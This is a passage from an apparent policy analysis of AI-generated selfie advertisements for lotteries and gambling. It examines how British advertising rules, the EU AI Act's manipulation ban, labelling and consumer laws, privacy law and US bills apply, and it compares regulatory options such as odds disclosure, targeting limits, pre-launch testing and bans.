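The industry's voluntary standards are similar. Under advertising standards that the North American Association of State and Provincial Lotteries adopted in 1999, members should not promote lotteries as an alternative to work or a route to financial security, or present winning as the probable outcome. They should also make the odds readily available. A picture of the player in Fiji could meet all these standards, because it presents winning as delightful rather than probable. Other voluntary schemes are narrower, such as the National Council on Problem Gambling (NCPG) campaign to discourage people from giving lottery tickets to children. NCPG's *Gift Responsibly Campaign Achieves Milestone with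 Record Global Support* (2024) lists New York's commission among the campaign's supporters.

### Countries that restrict the advertising itself

Some countries restrict whether gambling companies can advertise at all, so their regulators spend less time on what the images in ads imply. In a British parliamentary debate in April 2026, a speaker said that Italy, Spain, Australia, the Netherlands and Belgium had meaningful restrictions (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

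Italy's "Dignity Decree" of 2018 banned nearly all advertising for games with cash prizes, including online. It exempted national lotteries with a deferred draw, in which people buy tickets well before the winning numbers are drawn. The ban would cover a selfie lens for scratch cards but might not cover one for the traditional Lotteria Italia. The exemption fits the evidence that fast games do more harm than slow ones, but it allows advertising for the product that depends most on daydreaming.

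In July 2023, the Netherlands banned untargeted advertising for online gambling, such as television commercials and billboards. The ban does not cover ordinary lotteries, and companies may still advertise online to selected audiences if they exclude young and vulnerable people. These rules could push advertisers towards personalisation, because a betting company that cannot use billboards may still be able to send a different generated image to each of its adult customers.

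It is hard to tell how well these bans work. The total Italians staked kept growing after 2018, but online gambling was growing in many countries, and nobody can know what Italians would have staked without the ban. The British lords who want a ban concluded that Britain has stronger evidence on advertising and harm than comparable countries, including ones that have already acted. They rely more on studies of how advertising affects gambling than on results from abroad.

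The House of Lords Liaison Committee's follow-up report, *Gambling Harm—Time for Action* (September 2026), estimated that 1.0 to 1.5 million adults in Great Britain gamble in a way that may be described as problem gambling. It called a comprehensive ban on gambling advertising the most effective way to reduce gambling harm, but asked the government to assess the risk of lottery advertising before including lotteries in the ban. It also considered the present, partly self-regulatory system insufficient. *House of Lords committee urges near-total ban on gambling advertising* (Evans, 2026) reported that the committee wants the Gambling Commission to replace the ASA as the main regulator of gambling advertisements.

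The government rejected the ban in November. It argued that a ban would not target the people most at risk and could make it harder to tell licensed companies from illegal ones, according to *UK rejects Lords’ call for gambling ad ban* (Bjoerck, 2026). The committee had heard a similar argument, that customers would move to illegal sites, and was unconvinced. The government did agree to try to close a gap in the Gambling Act that limits ministers' powers over online gambling advertising. That change might not affect a National Lottery lens, because the 1993 Act governs National Lottery advertising.

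### The three campaigns under the British rules

British rules don't bind New York or Washington, but applying them to all three campaigns makes it easier to compare the pictures.

| Feature | Rule it could break | A likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| The EuroMillions lens shows a 20-year-old in Fiji | No under-25s in a significant role | The player chose to appear |
| The EuroMillions lens offers a "dream lifestyle" | Money problems | The trips were real prizes, and a holiday is an "other benefit" |
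| Washington's app reportedly made a topless picture | No link to seduction or sexual success | It was a software error with no such message |
| "Picture a Win" illustrates whatever a player would do with the jackpot | Money problems, if the player wants to clear a debt | The player wrote the wish |
| "Picture a Win" aims to make a win seem possible | Misleading people about their chances | People do win |

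The "dream lifestyle" in the EuroMillions announcement that Ads of the World published would probably be acceptable under the rulings on the fisherman and the wedding. It would seem less acceptable if the lens began with a picture of the player's actual kitchen.

The wish campaigns carry a risk that a fixed menu avoids. Many people asked what they would do with a jackpot will say they would pay off the mortgage or quit their job. An AI picture of either would repeat what the ASA objected to in the Health Lottery advertisement, or suggest that the lottery is an alternative to employment. The New York Lottery published its pictures itself, so it could choose which wishes to show. Allwyn's Powerball campaign invites people to use a lens that will draw almost anything they request, and a filter for nudity would not block a picture of someone quitting their job.

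Flattering images of players could also break a rule. A lottery that made players better-looking in its winning scenes would come close to linking play with enhanced attractiveness, even if the players were delighted and never noticed the change.

### Policing pictures that one person sees

Two complaints about the Alexander-Arnold video, one from a researcher at the University of Bristol, were enough for the ASA to check it, because anyone there could watch it. When each viewer gets a different picture, nobody else can check it unless the viewer keeps a copy. A player who asked for the picture and liked it has no reason to complain, and competitors and researchers will never see it. The woman in Washington did complain, but the lottery said it had not seen her picture.

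The ASA's usual remedy is also much less effective against personalised pictures. It told Midnite that the video "must not appear again in the form complained of", but a picture generated for one person would probably never appear again in that form anyway. The ASA also told Midnite not to feature people with strong appeal to under-18s. That instruction would work better because it applies to every picture the company might make.

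A regulator could check a sample. If a share $p$ of a campaign's pictures break a rule, the number of randomly chosen pictures that someone must inspect to have a 95% chance of finding at least one is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

If 1 picture in 20 shows somebody who seems under 25, an inspector needs to check about 59 pictures for a 95% chance of seeing one, which can be done in an afternoon. If 1 in 5,000 is obscene, the inspector needs to check about 15,000. Sampling can therefore catch faults in a campaign's design with fairly little work, but not rare accidents. It also works best with a fixed menu like the EuroMillions lens, where an inspector can try each of the ten scenes with a range of faces. If a lens lets users type any wish, the inspector also has to guess what they will type.

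Targeting can break the rules even when the picture is acceptable, but a sample of pictures does not show who received them. In October 2026 the ASA upheld a complaint about a betting affiliate's advertisement that had appeared when someone searched for "self exclusion bookies". Self-exclusion lets people bar themselves from gambling. *ASA Rules Against Affiliate Ad On Self-Exclusion Search* (2026) reports that the advertisement was not responsibly targeted and so breached rule 1.3, a general duty of responsibility. The same reasoning should apply if an operator sends customers pictures of themselves winning when they are trying to stop gambling.

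Anyone can check which advertisements appear for a search phrase, but nobody outside the company can reproduce a private message that software chose for one customer based on that customer's losses. The blog post *Gambling* reports that a committee of MPs asked the Gambling Commission to commission research into the harms of National Lottery marketing, especially personalised advertising, and to share data on how often people play and how much they spend. To find out whether heavy players are sent more images of themselves, researchers would need to match the operator's spending records to its log of what each customer was sent.

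## How AI, consumer and privacy law apply, and what new rules could do

Gambling codes apply to the advertisement a player sees. A lottery that makes pictures from selfies must also obey AI, consumer and privacy laws, which cover parts of the process that the codes largely miss, such as the software, the photograph and the choice of who gets which picture. Most of these laws were not written with lotteries in mind, so applying them takes some guesswork.

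### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a short list of practices, including AI systems that use manipulative techniques and systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. Neither ban applies to Allwyn in Britain, but shops in Ireland, France and several other EU countries also sell EuroMillions tickets. Suppose that Anna, the occasional player who sees herself in Fiji beside the printed odds, uses the same lens in Dublin.

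The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, first published in February 2025, set four conditions for the AI Act's ban on manipulation to apply. A company must supply or use an AI system, the system must use a banned technique, the technique must aim to distort someone's behaviour or have that effect, and the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. All four must hold, with a plausible causal link between them. Breaches carry the highest fines in the Act, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, so the guidelines recommend reading the ban narrowly.

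The lens meets the first condition, since Snap supplies an AI system and the lottery uses it.

The Act bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques. Anna can see the beach, her own face and the logo, so the lens is hardly subliminal in the ordinary sense. But in the guidelines, the word also covers techniques whose workings or effects a person remains unaware of. One example in them is "misdirection", in which a system draws attention to some content so that people miss the rest. A picture that distracts Anna from the odds comes fairly close to this broader meaning, and a face that blends hers with a stranger's comes closer, because she might like it without knowing why.

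The label "purposefully manipulative" fits better. It covers techniques designed to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice, typically by exploiting cognitive biases. One example in the guidelines is a system that uses someone's personal data to tailor persuasive messages. Disclosing the influence does not excuse it if the person can't resist. No one has to intend the manipulation, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also stresses. If software learned by itself that pictures of villas make a particular customer bet more, the operator could not escape the ban by saying nobody had planned it.

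Deception is the least likely charge, because the picture carries a label and the odds are accurate.

The third condition is harder to meet. The technique must "appreciably impair" Anna's ability to make an informed decision, so that she buys a ticket she would not otherwise have bought. Minor influence and lawful persuasion don't count. A regulator can act before the effect has occurred, but only if existing science or what is known about the system in use gives it enough reason to expect that effect. For lottery selfies, the science consists of experiments on other subjects, such as elections, soft drinks and cable television. That evidence would probably not be enough to act against a lottery that printed the odds.

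Two details in the guidelines would help the regulator. First, an informed decision includes understanding how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour, which people cannot learn from printed odds. Second, regulators normally consider the average member of the targeted group, but they can consider specific individuals when the manipulation is personalised. They could therefore judge a picture made for one heavy gambler by its effect on that gambler.

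Anna's case does not meet the harm requirement because she spends only the price of one ticket. The guidelines let regulators consider how many people a practice affects, but also require the effect on each individual to be significant. If a million people each bought one extra €2.50 ticket, they would spend €2.5 million in total, but probably none would suffer significant harm. A relapse into gambling disorder, however, can cause both financial and psychological harm, and the guidelines give more weight to harm that accumulates, lasts or falls on vulnerable people.

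The separate ban on exploiting vulnerability looks better suited to ads that target heavy players, and it does not require a manipulative technique. But it still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, and it covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Spending too much on lottery tickets is not listed, so a regulator would have to argue that gambling disorder is a disability, or that a player's debts amount to a specific economic situation. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither is certain to succeed.

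### Labels in the EU and New York

The AI Act also requires companies to label some generated images. The supplier of an image generator must mark its output in a form that software can detect, and a company that uses AI to make a deepfake must tell people it has done so. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus law postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 but did not change the labelling date, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Generators on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to adapt, as Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

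The Act defines a deepfake as generated content that resembles real people, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". Anna's picture resembles her and may resemble a real beach, but she knows she wasn't there. Her friends might think it was real if she sent it without comment, so a cautious lottery would label the picture anyway.

New York has a labelling law specifically for advertising, which took effect on 9 June 2026, as Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026) explained. Advertisers must conspicuously disclose any "synthetic performer" they know to be in an advertisement. This duty applies even if the advertisement is not misleading, according to Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026).

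This law most likely does not cover a picture of the viewer. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines a synthetic performer as a digital figure meant to look like a human performer "who is not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer", and a good picture of the viewer is recognisable as the viewer. Someone could argue that the viewer is not a "performer", so the picture resembles no identifiable performer and needs a label, but that seems a strained reading of a law about invented actors.

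The definition has odd consequences for selfie advertisements. If the software adds an invented companion to a picture of Anna at dinner in New York, the lottery may have to disclose the companion even though it does not have to disclose Anna's likeness. A likeness too poor for anyone to recognise might also count as a synthetic performer, and so require a disclosure that a good likeness would not. The same might be true of a deliberate blend of her face with a stranger's.

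Enforcement of New York's synthetic performer disclosure law looks light. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, and the text leaves unclear whether each of a million generated pictures would count as a separate advertisement. The law exempts the media that carry an advertisement. It doesn't expressly let individuals sue, so enforcement would probably fall to the state attorney general, according to McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law*. The New York Lottery could also argue that a state agency is not a "person, firm, corporation or association". New York was the only state with such a law when ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties* described it, though a similar bill was pending in California.

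An older New York statute protects the viewer's face more than the new law does. Sections 50 and 51 of the state's Civil Rights Law forbid businesses to use a living person's picture in advertising without written consent, and the new law leaves this protection intact. A company that generated advertisements from images of viewers' faces that it already had on file would need such consent, which it might try to obtain through its terms of service.

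### Whether a label helps someone who already knows

New York lawmakers justified the state's law by the need to tell viewers that "the content one is viewing is not real", in a passage quoted by the law firm MSK. Anna already knows that her picture is not real, because she took the selfie at home and asked for the picture. A label can therefore help her only if it changes how she reacts to it.

Some of the most relevant evidence on this comes from outside advertising. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky report three preregistered experiments with 673 people in total. Participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression, and some first read a warning that the video was fake. Most people still relied on the video when they judged whether the person was guilty,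 including people who said they believed the warning. The researchers could not rule out that the way they presented the task contributed to the result.

A warning has even less to correct in a picture of Anna in Fiji than in a fake confession, because the picture makes no factual claim about where she has been. Similarly, in 2013 the psychologist Marika Tiggemann and colleagues reported that labelling retouched fashion photographs as digitally altered did not make women any less dissatisfied with their own bodies. Most of those women presumably already knew that magazines retouch their pictures.

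Experiments on deepfake advertising give only indirect evidence of how an AI label would affect sales. In Lazarov's thesis, people who were more aware of deepfakes were less inclined to buy, which suggests that a label could hurt sales. But their awareness came from before the study, and a label might not create it. They also watched advertisements that could pass as ordinary footage, which a generated picture of the viewer winning can't. No experiment seems to have randomly added an AI label to a picture of the viewer and recorded what the viewer bought.

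The label may still help Anna's friends see that she has not won anything, and it might keep Anna from later mistaking the picture for a real holiday photograph. But to decide about tonight's draw, she needs information about her chances of winning.

### Unfair selling

A regulator can use consumer law without proving significant harm. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to lead an average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made, so the regulator need not show that anyone's behaviour changed. According to the European Commission's guidelines on AI, which borrow from this law, even accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a distorting way. The EU's highest court also accepted in 2024 that cognitive biases can impair a consumer's decisions. A lottery therefore can't defend an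 advert just by arguing that a sensible person would have read the odds.

The directive also has a blacklist of practices that are always unfair, including creating the false impression that a consumer has won or will win a prize, when claiming it would cost them money. Anna's lens doesn't do this, but an unrequested picture of her holding a giant cheque, with a caption such as "Your win is waiting", could fall under this ban.

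If a practice is likely to affect a clearly identifiable group of vulnerable people in particular, regulators judge it by its effect on an average member of that group. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, the Commission's guidance on the directive also describes when personalisation may be unfair. Together, this test and the guidance give regulators a workable case against sending people AI-generated images of themselves winning when the operator knows they are struggling.

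Britain replaced its version of these rules in April 2025 with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. The tests are similar, but the Competition and Markets Authority can now fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first.

In the United States, the FTC can act against unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The FTC counts a small harm to many people as substantial, so a million unwanted tickets could qualify, even though they wouldn't meet the AI Act's test. But Anna can easily avoid the injury by not buying a ticket. The argument is stronger for someone with gambling disorder, and stronger against a private betting company than against a state lottery, over which the FTC has very little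 authority.

### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would keep the directive's tests and blacklist, apply directly in all member states and add rules for digital selling. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

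Several parts of the proposal could affect lottery pictures, including its definition of vulnerability, which would cover any "specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from belonging to a category such as the elderly. Someone in a gambling relapse would fit the proposed definition better than the current one.

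The proposal would also ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, whichever company runs them. A lens is arguably an interface, since Anna has to operate it, but a finished picture in her feed may just be content. The Commission could extend the list of banned designs without a new law, so it could in principle add selfie lenses if an experiment showed that they mislead gamblers.

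The biggest gap in the proposed rules concerns targeting. They would ban companies from using profiling to target advertisements at a person if they were reasonably certain that the person was a minor, or if the profiling used sensitive data such as health records. In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerability, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found no such ban in the proposal's article on advertising. An operator could therefore still argue that a list of its heaviest spenders contains only purchase records and no health data.

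The proposed Digital Fairness Act does not exclude gambling. The European Lotteries, an association of lottery operators, wants lawmakers to add an exclusion, according to *Digital Fairness Act Covers Gambling, European Lotteries Object* (Tupikova, 2026). Under the proposal, influencers would have to label each promotion "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". If a campaign like Allwyn's for Powerball ran in an EU country, every influencer's post would need one of these labels.

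Critics disagree about whether the proposal does too much or too little. The Commission estimates that it could prevent €13.7 billion in consumer losses a year, including the value of lost time. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) cites that figure in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* but argues that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users. Small businesses object to the cost and to overlapping requirements, according to EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026) had argued in May that rules based on categories of vulnerability would clash with existing protections in EU data and platform laws.

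### The selfie as personal data

In the EU and Britain, a selfie is personal data. A company needs a lawful reason to process it, must tell the person what it will be used for, and must not keep it longer than that purpose requires. Stricter rules, which usually require explicit consent, apply to biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. The software behind an augmented-reality lens may turn a viewer's face into numbers that could identify the viewer, but it uses them to draw the image. On a plain reading, the stricter rules would apply only once somebody used the numbers to recognise the viewer.

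Data-protection law is stronger on targeting. Anna can object to direct marketing at any time, and the company must then stop. The law also gives special protection to sensitive data, including health data, and in 2022 the EU's highest court held that this protection covers data from which sensitive facts can be inferred. An operator that uses betting records to work out who has gambling disorder is arguably handling health data, even if it doesn't label the data that way. If so, it would usually need explicit consent to use that inference for marketing, which few customers would knowingly give.

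Illinois has the toughest US law on face scans. Since 2008, its Biometric Information Privacy Act has required private companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry, and to publish a schedule for destroying it. People can sue for $1,000 each if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it was reckless. A betting company that negligently scanned 100,000 players' faces without written consent could owe $100 million. In 2022, Snap agreed to pay $35 million to settle claims that its lenses and filters had broken this law. Snap denied the claims and said its lenses did not collect data that could identify a person.

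The Illinois law exempts state agencies and contractors working for them, so it might not cover a selfie lens for the state lottery, though it would cover the same lens for a private casino app.

Deletion has to cover the numbers that encode the face as well as the photograph. Under a 2021 settlement with the FTC, the photo app company Everalbum had to delete the face data it had derived from users' photos without their consent, along with the models it had trained on those photos.

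### American bills on AI in betting

The best-known American bill on AI in gambling is the SAFE Bet Act, sponsored by Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representative Paul Tonko. The version they reintroduced in March 2025 would stop sports-betting companies from using AI to track an individual's bets or to create promotions aimed at that individual. The restriction on promotions would rule out most personalised generative images for sports betting, but it would not affect lottery draws.

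The bill has not become law. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reported in *美民主黨議員促賭博改革 防沉迷、護消費權益* that its two sponsors were still campaigning for it in September 2026. The bill would also limit deposits and bets and require checks on whether customers can afford their gambling. The sponsors are promoting a second bill to protect users of prediction markets, where people trade on the outcomes of events. The American Gaming Association opposes federal involvement and argues that state regulators already protect consumers.

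In *I'm Fighting to Hold Betting Companies Accountable*, a letter to constituents, Tonko (2026) described a 24-year-old sports bettor who died by suicide. When his parents recovered his phone a month later, it was still receiving offers from betting companies. Tonko does not establish whether AI was involved in the offers, which could have been ordinary scheduled messages.

As part of an ongoing investigation, Blumenthal also questioned betting companies and prediction markets in October 2026 about their VIP schemes for valued customers, according to SBC Americas' *Blumenthal steps up VIP probe by quizzing leading sportsbooks, prediction markets* (2026). Their answers could show whether operators already use generated images to win these customers back.

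A bill from July 2026 would require online sportsbooks and prediction markets to verify users' ages with facial recognition, according to *New bill aims to introduce facial recognition technology for online bettors* (Dawson, 2026). This could keep children out, but unless the companies had to delete the scans, it would also give them a picture of every customer's face, which is all they would need to make advertisements depicting that customer.

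### Comparing the options

| Option | How it would work | Cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | Regulators use existing law | None at first, but harm may go unnoticed | Outsiders cannot see the pictures |
| AI label | Tells viewers that the picture is artificial | Very low | The viewer already knows |
| Odds on the image | Puts the chance of winning beside the prize | Low | Players may know the odds and buy anyway |
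| Consent for each image | Stops pictures that nobody requested | An extra tap for each picture | People agree without thinking |
| No targeting of at-risk players | Keeps the pictures from those likeliest to be harmed | Lost sales to heavy spenders | Operators must first work out who is at risk |
| Deletion of selfies | Prevents later use of the face | Low | Does not affect the first purchase |
| Testing before launch | Measures the effect before the public sees the pictures | A trial with thousands of people | Tests may leave out those most at risk |
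| Ban for gambling | Removes the pictures altogether | Lost enjoyment and sales | The evidence of harm is indirect |

Making no new rules is easiest to defend for lenses like Anna's, because nobody has shown that they cause harm. But nobody is likely to find out whether they do, because each player sees a different picture and the operator holds the sales records. Lawmakers who prefer to wait for evidence could at least require operators to keep copies of the pictures and records of who received them.

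Printing the odds would give viewers relevant information. Evans (2026), in *EU Digital Fairness Act would tighten rules on loot boxes*, reports that the Act would similarly require video game sellers to give clearer odds for loot boxes, which are random rewards that players pay for. The wording also matters, since gamblers in a 2020 study by the psychologist Philip Newall and colleagues thought they were less likely to win when a label gave the share of bets that a game keeps than when it gave the equivalent share that it pays out. A lottery should also have to print the odds of winning enough to pay for the scene in its ad, rather than the odds of winning any prize. Even well-worded odds would do little for players who care mainly about having *some* chance.

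Asking for consent each time would matter for advertisements that show people their own face without warning, but would make little difference to a lens that people open themselves. It would also be poor protection for someone with gambling disorder, who may agree to the picture when their mood makes it most harmful.

The case for keeping the pictures away from at-risk players rests on better evidence than the other options have. Those players supply a large share of gambling revenue, they react more strongly to gambling cues, and Norwegian heavy spenders cut back after the operator contacted them. The practical difficulty is finding them. Suppose, to take invented but plausible figures, that 0.5% of customers have a gambling problem, and that software correctly flags 80% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The share of flagged customers who really have a problem is then

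$$\frac{0.005 \times 0.80}{0.005 \times 0.80 + 0.995 \times 0.05} \approx 7\%.$$

More than nine in ten of the customers flagged would be flagged wrongly. The only consequence would be that about 5% of customers don't get images of themselves, whereas the same error rate would be a serious fault in a system that closed people's accounts. The operator would lose more than 5% of the benefit, because the flagged customers would tend to be its biggest spenders. Protecting customers this way would also require sensitive inferences about them, so a rule should forbid operators from using the list of flagged customers for sales.

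Testing before launch would provide the evidence that the other options lack. An operator could randomly assign customers to see either an AI-generated picture of themselves or an ordinary advertisement, then compare what they bought and how they rated their chances of winning. The trial would probably have to exclude people with gambling problems, so its results would be least informative about the group of most concern. According to the European Commission, the AI Act exempts research only if it is purely scientific and is not a test in real-world conditions, so a lottery that tried out the pictures on paying customers would have to comply with the ban on manipulation during the trial.

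The operator also has a conflict of interest. If the trial shows that pictures of players as winners sell more tickets, the company has good reason to present that as a success. A testing rule would therefore need to require operators to send the results to a regulator, with a limit set in advance on how much the pictures may increase spending or distort players' estimates of their chances.

A ban on self-depicting images in gambling advertisements would be the easiest rule to enforce, because an inspector would need only one example to prove a breach. It would also take away a harmless amusement from most players, and lotteries could still show the same beach with a model on it. Its effect on harm would depend on how much the viewer's own face adds to the advertisement's effect, which nobody has measured for gambling. In Britain, ministers would first need wider powers over online gambling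 advertisements, and according to Bjoerck, the government was still looking for a suitable bill in November.

American lawmakers would also face a constitutional obstacle. Under a test that the Supreme Court set in 1980, a government that restricts truthful advertising for a lawful product must show that the rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. In 1999 the court used this test to rule that a federal ban on broadcasting casino advertisements could not be applied in a state where the casinos were legal. A ban on AI-generated images of the viewer winning would be vulnerable to the same challenge if it relied on experiments with soft drinks. A rule that made private companies print the odds would be more likely to survive, because courts are more tolerant of laws that require plain factual statements in advertising.

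State lotteries are an exception, because a state does not violate free speech by controlling its own advertising. The legislatures of New York and Washington could forbid their lotteries to use pictures of the player without first proving that the pictures cause harm, though the states might lose revenue.
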